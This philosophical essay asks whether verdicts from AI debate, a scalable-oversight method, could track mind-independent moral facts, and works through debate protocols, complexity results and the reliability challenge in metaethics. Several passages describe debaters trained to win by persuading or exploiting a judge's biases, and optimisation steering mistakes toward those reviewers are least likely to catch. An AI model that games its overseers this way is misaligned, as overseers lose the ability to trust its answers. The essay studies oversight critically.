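# Why AI debate verdicts on ethics would track mind-independent moral facts: the reliability challenge

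## AI debate, moral realism and the question of evidence

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to answer directly. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that a system that learns to win debates before a competent judge would also learn to give true and useful answers.

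The hope that debate favors correct answers is harder to justify for moral questions. Many philosophers think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, and some add that moral facts have no effects on the world. If they are right, it isn't obvious why the side that persuades the judge should tend to be correct.

### How the game works

The simplest version of debate goes like this:

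1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The verdict is the judge's decision, and it determines which answer people accept. A human judge needs an instruction for choosing a winner, and Irving and colleagues suggest something like rewarding the agent who said the most useful true thing. The debate matters mostly during training. Afterwards, the agents can state their answers without debating.

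"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the Alaskan summer, and an agent that switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. One line can be enough because each agent picks its best available reply at every turn, so any stronger line would have come up. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate professional moves can still watch one game, count the score, and conclude that the winner is probably the better player.

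The leaf claim is the last disputed statement in such a line, and the judge must settle it without further help. In the holiday debate, it concerns how quickly a passport office works, which the judge can look up.

All of this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they expect both agents to end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can and looking for details the other has missed. Their own evidence was a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which two agents could see the whole image but a judge program saw only six pixels. The program identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing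 them and the liar had to commit to its answer in advance.

Later theoretical work has found problems with the claim and offered partial fixes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses arguments that a dishonest debater can build easily but an honest one cannot feasibly refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol under which honesty is the best strategy on each individual question.

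A different weakness matters more for ethics. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that lying requires believing one's statement to be false. A debater that sincerely holds the wrong view may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one. In the original design, both debaters can be copies of one model, so they will usually share moral opinions. If a shared opinion is mistaken, the copy arguing for the truth is the one that has to lie, and the central claim gives no reason to expect the truth to win.

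### Moral facts that have no effects

Moral realism is the view that moral claims report facts and that some of those claims are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes this as the common ground among realists. The version that matters here adds that the truth of these claims does not depend on anyone's attitudes, which philosophers call stance-independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains the idea with a diamond. The diamond is carbon whatever people think, and everybody could be wrong about that. Its price of $1,000 does depend on what people think, because if everybody thought it was worth more, it would be worth more. A realist of this kind thinks the wrongness of cruelty is independent of people's attitudes in the same way as the diamond's being carbon.

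Mind-independent moral facts do not depend on opinions about the matter, but they can depend on minds in other ways. Whether someone's suffering matters, for example, depends on there being suffering, which is a mental state. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a stance as an attitude or activity, actual or counterfactual, and counts a fact as stance-independent if a full account of what it consists in mentions no stance. This rules out the view that moral facts are facts about what people approve of now. Because the definition includes counterfactual stances, it also rules out the view that they are facts about what people would approve of after ideal reflection.

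Realism of this kind doesn't imply that anyone knows the moral facts. If those facts don't depend on what people think, everyone could be wrong about them, so a realist who also claims that people have moral knowledge has to argue for that separately.

Some realists go further and hold that moral facts are causally inert, meaning that they have no effects and so do not produce our beliefs about them. In *The Reliability Challenge in Moral Epistemology*, Lutz quotes the philosopher David Enoch describing at least the basic normative truths this way. The usual comparison is with numbers, since seven's being prime does not cause anything. On this view, a beating causes bruises and fear, but its wrongness has no further effects.

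Many realists deny that moral facts are causally inert. Those who identify moral properties with natural ones, or tie them closely together, say that Hitler's depravity helps to explain what he did, and that kindness helps to explain why people cooperate. If they are right, a moral fact could be among the causes of a judge's opinion, much as the weather is among the causes of a forecaster's. The difficulty for debate is greatest with inert moral facts, and from here on "moral realism" without qualification means the view that includes them.

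The remaining term, intuition, means a judgement that strikes someone as correct without that person having inferred it from other judgements. Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* describes an influential account that groups intuitions with perceptual appearances. A stick half under water can look bent even to someone who knows it is straight. Similarly, a moral claim can seem true to someone who doesn't believe it, and can seem true when it is false. On this account, an intuition also differs from a hunch or a guess. Intuitions matter to debate because the argument stops at a leaf claim, and when that claim is a moral one, the judge can't check it with an outside authority.

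### Two readings of a verdict

On the evidential reading, a debate verdict is a fallible sign of a moral fact that holds whatever the verdict is. On the rival view, a correctly run procedure makes its answer correct. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay, 2007) gives the example of musical chairs, where the last player seated is the winner because the players have followed the rules. The verdict and the fact can differ only on the evidential reading, so only that reading needs an explanation of why they should match.

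Debate's developers did not commit themselves to the evidential reading for ethics. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) distinguishes two things that developers might train an AI system to identify: actions that humans consider good, and actions that are good "in some objective and universal sense", even if most people alive today do not think so. The paper takes no position on whether any actions are good in the objective sense, but it says that, whatever one's philosophical view, this sense of good is "not yet available as a target for AI training".

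Irving and Askell's own target is human values after correction. Alignment could mean giving the answer a person would give if they had no biases, had all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. Irving and Askell call this idea reflective equilibrium, a philosophers' term for the state in which someone has adjusted their general principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together. They are wary of it because real people may have no well-defined equilibrium, and they expect individuals and cultures to disagree even if they reach one. They also remark that any alignment scheme is both a training algorithm and a proposed definition of alignment.

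A realist who treats moral verdicts as evidence of mind-independent moral facts is claiming more than Irving and Askell did, because the answer a person would give after endless reflection is still a fact about attitudes. Their hypothesis does mention "true, useful answers", and that phrase can be taken literally for questions about passports and pixels. But their remarks on the objective sense of "good" are a reason not to take it literally for ethics.

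"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) says it is easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. It leaves open whether arguments could talk people out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with, and defers experiments on biased moral judges to future work.

### The stranger and the neighbour

Suppose two AI systems debate whether a distant stranger's suffering matters as much as a neighbour's. The question comes from Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written during the refugee crisis in East Bengal. Singer argued that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away.

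Alice, who answers yes, can start from the pond. Bob can reply that help for a neighbour is more certain to arrive and do some good. Alice can answer this factual point with facts about relief organisations, or grant it and observe that it concerns how well help works, not how much the suffering matters. Bob's better reply appeals to relationships. Looking back three decades later, Singer (2004) reported in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed the point about distance as such. His critics held instead that people have special obligations to family, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens. Alice can answer that owing more to a neighbour does not make the neighbour's pain matter more, and Bob can deny that what we owe people can be separated so neatly from how much their pain matters.

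Around this point in the debate, there are no more empirical facts to appeal to. The leaf claim might be that being someone's neighbour does not in itself make a person's suffering count for more. The judge considers the claim and relies on whether it seems true.

Judges will differ on that. Singer quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who listed the people to whom "we should all agree" that we owe special kindness. The list runs from parents and children through neighbours and fellow countrymen to, perhaps, members of one's own race. After reading the same transcript, a judge with Sidgwick's list in mind would probably side with Bob, and a judge who shares Singer's outlook would side with Alice. On the evidential reading, at least one of these verdicts is wrong, but the transcript doesn't show which.

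Language models have now debated moral questions with each other. In 2019 Irving and Askell considered natural-language debate well beyond the AI of the day, so they proposed that people play the debaters. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes pairs of language models debating 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models had up to four rounds to agree, with no separate judge. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 sided with the person asking in 78.8% of cases in one pairing and 84.9% in the other, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most cases the two models agreed at once, which is consistent with both being right but also with both having absorbed the same opinions.

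### Winning by moving the judge

A debater wins by persuading the judge. Irving and Askell state that debaters train only to win, with no motive to reach a truth separate from the human's judgements. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, which used subjective questions, models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's assigned persona over the side that matched their own earlier opinion, although they argued more persuasively for their own. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports on a model trained by debating moral dilemmas in a tournament that it also judged. Its ratings of argument quality resembled those of human annotators, but the training did not improve its moral judgement on separate tests. These experiments show that a model can please a judge without judging well, but neither measured agreement with stance-independent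 moral facts, and it is hard to see how one could.

Debate on ordinary questions can meet the reliability challenge because the facts can affect the evidence the judge receives. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. In the digit experiment, the pixels serve as the revealed coin. A different image would have had different pixels, so the judge program would have received different evidence.

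In the debate about the stranger and the neighbour, the judge receives a series of sentences, which prompt thoughts and feelings about ponds, neighbours and people far away. The causes of these sentences and reactions lie in the debaters' training and in the judge's upbringing and biology. If moral facts are causally inert, they are not among those causes. Then even if the stranger's suffering really did matter less, with everything else unchanged (many realists would deny that this is coherent), the debaters would make the same statements, the judge would have the same intuitions, and Alice would win or lose exactly as before. The judge would be deciding without access to the moral fact, like someone calling a covered coin.

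Singer drew a related distinction in 1972, when he wrote that nearness may make us more likely to help someone without showing that we ought to. Explaining why a judge favours the neighbour is likewise different from giving a reason to think the judge is correct. Anyone who treats the verdict as evidence needs to connect the two, and so faces what philosophers call the reliability challenge, which is to explain why people's moral beliefs tend to match the moral facts at all.

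## What winning a debate shows about the judge

A theorem about debate shows that, under ideal conditions, two strong debaters can lead a weak judge to answers the judge could never have found alone. Those answers are right by the judge's own standard, so whether verdicts on ethics track mind-independent moral facts, as a realist might hope, depends largely on where that standard comes from.

### The judge as a function

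To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a mathematical function, H, which takes a statement as input and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). H's running time may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for example as its square or cube. A function whose running time doubled with every added symbol would be too slow.

A judge working alone computes H(q) for the question q. If one agent helps, it can supply some supporting material x, and the answer is yes if some x would make the judge accept. A second agent makes life harder for the first, because Alice now needs a move that the judge will accept whatever Bob says in reply. With more rounds, the condition for Alice to win becomes:

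∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The condition is that there is an opening move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further move for Alice, and so on, until the judge accepts. If both sides play perfectly, Alice wins when the condition holds and Bob wins when it doesn't.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a fast judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as deciding who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. A fast judge working alone can handle only problems in the class P, and one who checks a single agent's evidence can handle those in NP. Computer scientists generally expect PSPACE to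 be much larger than either class, though Open Problem Garden's *P vs. PSPACE* lists whether it is larger than even P as unsolved.

Counting prime numbers shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her count, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob points to the second half, where the lie is. Alice splits that into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob points to the second part again. Two more rounds bring them to the number 15, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Four halvings were enough for sixteen numbers, and twenty would be enough for about a million.

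Suppose the judge thinks 15 is prime but makes no other mistakes. Alice can then defend the answer seven against anything Bob tries. If she says six, Bob can narrow the dispute to 15 and win. Both debaters play perfectly, and they find how many numbers up to 16 this judge would call prime.

In the theorem, we start with a problem and then choose a judge to suit it, which is easy for primes because we know how to test for them. In ethics we start with the judge, and H is whatever that person happens to accept. To choose a judge whose H matches the moral facts, we would already need a way to tell which judges accept the right answers. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and leave it to experiment whether debate works with people.

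### Better debaters, same disagreement

Judges can reach opposite verdicts on the stranger and the neighbour even when both debaters argue perfectly, as a small invented example shows. Alice, who says the stranger's suffering matters as much as the neighbour's, has two possible openings, and Bob has two possible replies. One judge thinks personal ties make no difference to how much pain matters, and the other thinks they do.

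| Alice opens with | Bob replies that | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drowning child | Distant help is less certain | Accepts Alice's answer | Accepts Alice's answer |
| The drowning child | Neighbours have special ties | Accepts Alice's answer | Rejects Alice's answer |
| Pain feels the same anywhere | Distant help is less certain | Accepts Alice's answer | Accepts Alice's answer |
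| Pain feels the same anywhere | Neighbours have special ties | Accepts Alice's answer | Rejects Alice's answer |

Alice wins before the first judge with either opening, but Bob wins before the second by talking about ties, whichever way Alice opens. The theorem predicts both results. Stronger debaters would make each judge's verdict more predictable, but they would not bring the two verdicts any closer together.

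### Human judgement as an oracle

The original theorem assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras drop that assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Under suitable assumptions, the judge also needs only a fixed number of human judgements, no matter how long the disputed work is.

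They represent human judgement as an oracle, meaning a black box that answers any question in a single step. The oracle can also include other outside feedback, such as search results or camera readings. Their motivating example is a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, "where correctness is defined by human judgement". That makes sense for contracts, because a human judge in a court may ultimately decide what they mean.

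A second example shows how closely the protocol follows human opinion. An AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to leave out clearly flawed studies. It leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call that study clearly flawed. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%.

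Instead of the flawed study, the debate could be about the claim that distance does not matter in itself. Alice forecasts that three quarters of raters will accept the claim, about three quarters do, and she wins. She would also win if distance did matter in itself and most of the raters were mistaken. Her forecast of opinion was good, but it is evidence about distance only if raters tend to be right about such things.

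Prover-estimator debate also scores Alice by the judge's verdict. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Alice breaks a problem into subclaims and Bob gives each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until the last round, when the judge gives an answer. Suppose Bob has given a probability of 0.3 to the claim that distance does not matter in itself, and Alice says this is too low. She scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the round if the judge accepts the claim and −0.3 if the judge rejects it, whether or not the claim is true.

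The main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, gives conditions under which trained debaters will answer almost all questions correctly. Here, "correct" means matching the answer that a full checking procedure would reach by consulting an oracle, which the paper describes both as human judgement and as the "ground-truth oracle". The two coincide in the paper's main example, where two systems argue about a large piece of software until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use, which a person can look up. A realist would have to argue that human judgement and the ground truth also coincide for moral claims.

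*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover and still has an oracle, so the dependence on an oracle does not come from having two debaters.

### When the oracle is wrong

Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for random variation in human answers but leave open what happens when the human oracle is wrong about some questions. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a partial answer. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small fraction of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets Bob overwrite the oracle's answers on up to that fraction of questions, so Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up wherever the errors were.

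This would be a hard test for most moral arguments. If Alice's case rests on an intuition about distance, Bob can overwrite the answers to every question about distance, since these make up a tiny share of the questions people answer. Alice would then lose even if she was right. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai made a similar point about deciding whether a computer program ever stops. Such losses might be acceptable for the sake of safety, but they mean that the protocol doesn't settle the question.

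In the same comment, Dai asked how anyone could measure what error rate to assume when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving replied that using more resources, such as teams of experts with more time, can sometimes produce more accurate answers. He also suggested raising the assumed error rate until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lowering it a little. For ethics, the first suggestion gets us closer to what careful people think after long reflection, and the second measures how cautious a system can be while still making progress. Neither gives an error rate relative to moral facts that have no effects.

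### Down to the leaf claim

The earlier debate stopped at a claim about being someone's neighbour, which mixes distance with personal ties. Distance alone looks easier to judge. Alice asks the judge to imagine two children, both strangers, with the same injury and the same pain. One is ten yards away and the other ten thousand miles away, and the judge could save either one just as easily and with the same certainty. Bob may object that real rescues are never like this, and Alice can answer that she is only holding other things equal to see whether distance matters. The remaining question is whether the nearer child's pain matters more.

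Alice can argue that distance makes no difference to how the pain feels, and the judge can confirm this from the description of the case. But her conclusion follows only if how much a pain matters depends entirely on things that distance doesn't change, such as how it feels. Bob can dispute that premise, which then becomes the debate's new leaf claim. It is more abstract than the old one but just as much a moral claim. Alice could support it with a further principle or another imagined case, and Bob could dispute that too.

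In the software debate, a chain of reasons like this one ends with a fact about a computer. Here it ends with an intuition, when the judge finds one of Alice's moral claims plausible enough to accept without another reason. Most people would probably accept the claim about distance, which makes the verdict easy to predict, but the judge still hasn't checked the claim against anything.

Perhaps a judge could do better by considering several intuitions together. Debate is poorly suited to this because it follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarise all the evidence and the other could attack any part of the summary. They expect this to work when the considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but are unsure about other cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about using AI systems for safety research,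 argues that existing protocols may fail on hard-to-check tasks because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. One person's moral intuitions are probably correlated. If a judge reacts in the same way to the pond, the two children and a principle of impartiality, all three reactions may come from the same upbringing, so the judge should not count them as independent evidence.

### What could serve as the pixel

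A judge has no evidence about a coin that nobody reveals, but Irving and colleagues designed a game to show how little evidence a judge needs. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. One tells the truth and the other lies. They can say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are, but each can reveal only one pixel, which is the only thing they can't lie about.

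In one example, Alice and Bob debate what an image shows. Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says that it is a blade of grass beside a dog. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to explain this with a new lie that fits everything he has already said. The debate continues this way until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. Often neither of them has to reveal a pixel. Bob could win by revealing any pixel whose colour Alice misstated, so if he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right. In informal play the honest side usually won, although *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that human liars may give themselves away in ways that AI systems would not.

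Irving and Askell list "some checkable facts" among the requirements for a useful experiment. A judge must be able to look these facts up or recognise them as true once someone presents them.

A judge can check many of the facts in an ethical debate, such as whether a relief organisation delivers what it promises, and these facts may settle a large share of practical moral disagreements. A judge can also check for consistency. If Bob says that distance matters and then says that a child's pain would matter no less if she moved to another country, his claims are inconsistent. But he can fix this by giving up either claim, and a fully consistent set of moral views can still be false. Neither kind of check can establish that distance does not matter in itself.

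Expert opinion is another candidate. For debates between specialists, Irving and Askell propose using an answer that the debaters or their field agree on, which they describe as only approximate truth. Agreement among physicists is evidence because experiments shape their opinions. If moral facts are causally inert, they don't shape moral experts' opinions, so we need to explain why the experts' agreement would track those facts, just as we do for the judge's intuition.

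A realist could say that people recognise some moral truths by intuition, much as Irving and Askell allow that a judge recognises some facts on sight. Perhaps they do, but someone who recognises a truth and someone who finds a falsehood compelling may have the same experience, so the judge can't tell from the feeling of recognition which has happened. The photograph determined the pixel's colour, and for an intuition to be the same kind of evidence, something would have to connect it to the moral fact.

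A second advantage of pixels is that a debater can choose which one to show but cannot change its colour, whereas a debater can word a moral claim to make it seem more or less plausible to the judge. Irving and colleagues expect the best debaters to try to influence judges' biases, which would make verdicts more reliable if biases are easier to reduce than to strengthen, and less reliable otherwise.

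### Debate as an amplifier

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's existing abilities and biases. A strong judge can follow arguments that they couldn't have invented, check whether those arguments are consistent and fit the facts, and drop a bias once a debater points it out. A weak judge may reward debaters for confirming a bias, and training then makes the debaters better at confirming it. Irving and Askell suggest, only as an intuition, that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail for those below it. The range of ability between judges who fail and judges who succeed could be very wide, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

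Irving and colleagues describe one way to fall below the threshold. Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, and Bob's best refutation depends on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Bob may lose because people tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion (belief bias). Similarly, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI systems do safety research, optimisation concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In a moral debate, the mistakes hardest to catch would be false claims that seem obviously true to the judge.

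Irving and colleagues suggest remedies such as training judges, giving better judges more weight, or taking a majority vote, which are all sensible if we can tell good judging from bad. Irving and Askell point out that a majority vote can make slightly good judgement very good, but can also make slightly bad judgement worse. Even on factual questions, it is hard to say how much the debate contributes. *Confirmation bias a challenge for scalable oversight* (2026) reanalysed some earlier successes of simple oversight methods and found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't.

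A realist has to say that a judge is strong on a moral leaf claim only if the judge's intuitions about it tend to match the moral facts. The same person could be well above the threshold on the empirical question of whether aid will arrive and below it on the moral question of whether distance matters. If the judge's intuitions about the leaf claims have no connection with the moral facts, debate won't create one.

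Irving and colleagues (2018) question whether people would let go of wrong moral sentiments. They propose choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are often biased and testing whether the bias shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three. Irving and Askell have in mind a study in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to real employers under randomly chosen names, some typical of White applicants and some of African American applicants. The name affected how often employers replied. In a debate, an argument against an applicant that rested on the name might look so plainly racist that some judges would change their minds.

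Nobody knows which of those applicants deserved a reply, but the experiment would still work, as Irving and Askell say, because most people agree that the answer should not depend on the applicant's name. The standard for success is therefore a moral judgement that the experimenters and most judges already share, and a good result would show that debate can bring people's decisions into line with it. If that judgement were mistaken, a debate that reinforced it would still count as a success.

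## The demand to explain why moral beliefs match moral facts

The reliability challenge began as a problem about mathematics. In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), Paul Benacerraf described two things that philosophers want from an account of mathematical truth. It should read mathematical sentences like any others, so that "seventeen is prime" names a thing and describes it, just as "Paris is large" does. It should also allow people to know some mathematics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, it is unclear how any account can do both.

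If "seventeen" names an object, that object has no effects. Benacerraf favoured a causal theory of knowledge, popular at the time, on which people can know about something only if they are causally related to it. Nobody is causally related to seventeen, so it seems that either mathematics isn't about such objects or nobody knows any mathematics. Lutz notes that Benacerraf didn't accept this conclusion but offered the argument as a puzzle for realists like himself.

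Most philosophers have since given up the causal theory. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, points out that someone can know today that tomorrow's newspaper will exist, although it can't affect anyone yet. Alvin Goldman, who developed the causal theory, exempted a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on observation), and most philosophers would count mathematical knowledge as a priori. Clarke-Doane (2015), in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, doubts that ethics has a problem like Benacerraf's, because moral beliefs are about people, actions and events, which affect us.

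Hartry Field's *Realism, Mathematics, and Modality* (1989) raises the same worry without the causal condition. In a passage that Lutz quotes, Field imagines someone who claims that nearly all their beliefs about a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing connects those beliefs with what happens there. We don't need a theory of knowledge to find that claim hard to accept. Field grants that numbers exist and that there may be good reasons to believe in them. He asks only how mathematicians' beliefs could match the facts about numbers so well.

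### From numbers to morals

David Enoch applied Field's question to ethics. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, he says it is uncontroversial that realists owe some account of how people have access to moral and other normative truths, but that philosophers disagree about exactly what the challenge is. He came to understand it as a demand to explain why people's moral judgements correlate with the truth, so that the ones they accept are very often true and the ones they reject are very often false. "Reliable" here means only that a large enough share of the beliefs is true. Schechter suggests comparing our moral view with one drawn at random from all possible coherent moral views. Ours can contain many mistakes and still be much closer to the truth than the random one.

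A correlation doesn't need explaining just because it is improbable. If a coin lands in some jumbled sequence over a hundred tosses, the chance of that exact sequence was 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but nobody looks for an explanation. A hundred heads in a row is just as improbable, yet everyone would look for an explanation. Schechter calls facts that need explaining in this way striking, and admits that he has no general theory of what makes a fact striking. Baras, in *Our Reliability Is In Principle Explainable*, gives the example of two coins that land the same way a hundred times running, which would make us suspect that they were connected. He also borrows Field's case of John and Judy, who supposedly have nothing to do with each other but keep turning up at the same cafés, cinemas and museums for a year. We would suspect that they were a couple.

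The argument about moral beliefs, adapted from Schechter's version, goes like this:

1. People's considered moral beliefs match the moral facts much more often than chance would predict.
2. If moral realism is true, this match is striking.
3. If moral realism is true, the match has no plausible explanation.
4. It is a cost of a theory if it leaves a striking fact without a plausible explanation.
5. So there is a cost to accepting moral realism together with premise 1.

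For debate verdicts, the argument needs an extra step, because a verdict depends on what the judge already accepts:

1. Verdicts on moral questions match the moral facts much more often than chance would predict.
2. They can do so only if the moral claims that judges accept without argument tend to be true.
3. If moral realism is true, it would be striking if those claims tended to be true.
4. If moral realism is true, nothing plausibly explains why they would.
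5. It is a cost of a theory if it leaves a striking fact without a plausible explanation.
6. So there is a cost to accepting moral realism together with the claim that verdicts are reliable evidence of moral facts.

A realist who gives up premise 1 of the first argument becomes a sceptic about morality, which few realists want to be. Giving up premise 1 of the second argument is easier, because someone who does so loses only a hope about debate and can still believe that cruelty is wrong.

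We could also make premise 1 more modest. Schechter notes that the more reliable we are, the more striking our reliability is. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of true moral claims and 40% of false ones. If we start out undecided about a claim and the judge accepts it, we should be 60% confident in it. If the judge instead accepted 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, we should be 95% confident. The weaker judge's record needs less explaining, but its verdicts are much weaker evidence.

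### Ways to explain a match

There are a few usual ways to explain why beliefs match facts, and moral realism excludes most of them.

| Explanation | Ordinary example | Can a moral realist use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts cause the beliefs | Rain makes people believe that it is raining | No, because moral facts have no effects |
| The beliefs make the facts | A banknote has its value because people treat it as having that value | No, because moral facts don't depend on attitudes |
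| Something explains both | A publisher's plans explain tomorrow's newspaper and also a reader's expectation of it | Possibly |
| Every coherent view is true of something | Two geometries describe two different kinds of space | No, because a coherent moral view can be wrong |

The last explanation is a serious option in mathematics. Balaguer, in *A Platonist Epistemology*, defends the view that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. If so, mathematicians with a consistent theory can hardly fail to describe something. Schechter describes a moral counterpart, in which there would be other properties besides rightness, such as rightness\* and rightness\*\*, and each community's word "right" would pick out whichever property fitted its own practice. Two communities with opposite views about distance could then both be correct, because they would be discussing different properties.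 Schechter doesn't count this as realism, since it leaves no room for a community to be badly wrong about morality.

The remaining option is a third factor that explains both why certain moral claims are true and why people believe them. Schechter thinks this is the realist's most promising direct reply, but no existing proposal satisfies him.

He also separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how a method of forming moral beliefs produces true ones. A realist can answer this fairly easily. Perhaps people are implicitly committed to some principles, such as that causing gratuitous suffering is wrong, and apply them to particular cases. If the principles are true and people apply them well, most of the resulting beliefs will be true. The argument is mainly about the second question, which is how people came to have a method that includes true principles.

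In the debate about the two injured children, we may be able to say exactly how the judge reached a verdict: the judge accepts that equal pains matter equally, and distance doesn't change the pain. If the principle is true, this explains why the judge got the case right. We still don't know why the judge holds a true principle, when someone else might have grown up with a false one. Using an AI judge wouldn't answer this question, since a model that learned its moral opinions from human writing would have true ones only if the writers did, or if something in its training improved on the writers' opinions.

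### Justifying a belief and explaining its reliability

Clarke-Doane thinks that many philosophers confuse explaining why our beliefs are reliable with justifying them, that is, arguing for or defending them. His main example is W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam's argument that physics cannot do without mathematics, so anyone who accepts physics should accept that there are numbers. If they were right, we would have a good reason to believe in numbers, but we still wouldn't know how mathematicians' beliefs about them came to match the facts. Balaguer's view, by contrast, would explain why mathematicians are reliable, but it doesn't show from scientific evidence that their beliefs are true.

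When Alice argues that distance doesn't matter because it makes no difference to how pain feels, she is justifying a claim. The judge may find her reason excellent, but we can still fairly ask why the moral reasons this judge finds excellent should tend to be good ones. Debaters have little incentive to ask this, since in its general form the question counts against Bob's moral premises as much as Alice's. Both sides could therefore argue well for a long time and never address the judge's reliability.

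Realists don't have to stay neutral about morality when they answer the question. In Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*| 

the charge is that the realist's own views are in tension, so the realist may draw on any of those views to relieve it. We do the same with eyesight, since the biology that explains why vision is reliable rests on things people have seen. This helps a realist who wants to defend a whole outlook. It is less help to someone who consults a debate to find out whether distance matters, if the explanation of the judge's reliability assumes an answer to that question.

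### Does an unexplained match undermine belief?

Field thought that if a match between beliefs and facts seems impossible to explain even in principle, this tends to undermine the beliefs. The apparent impossibility would be an undercutting defeater, meaning information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Enoch agrees, and in a passage quoted in *Explaining Our Moral Reliability* (Dogramaci 2016) he says that if we can't explain the correlation, we may conclude that there probably isn't one, and then we lose our justification. Schechter draws a weaker conclusion, that the lack of an explanation is a disadvantage of moral realism which the theory's advantages might outweigh. *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability* (Dogramaci 2022) takes a position in between, that thinking no explanation could exist creates serious tension but may not force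 us to doubt that we are reliable.

Baras observes that our ancestors were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone could explain how vision works. So lacking an explanation is a problem only when we have reason to think that none exists. Schechter imagines an oracle with an excellent record who tells you that your moral beliefs are highly reliable. You still wouldn't know why they were reliable, but you would have good evidence that they were, and it would be odd to give them up.

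With the matching coins, we can see that they match, so we keep that belief and doubt that the coins are independent. With the village in Nepal, nobody has checked the beliefs against the village, so we doubt the match itself. It seems to me<br>

that the difference lies in whether we have independent evidence of the match. Where we have it, a missing explanation counts against the theory. Where we don't, it also counts against the belief that there is a match.

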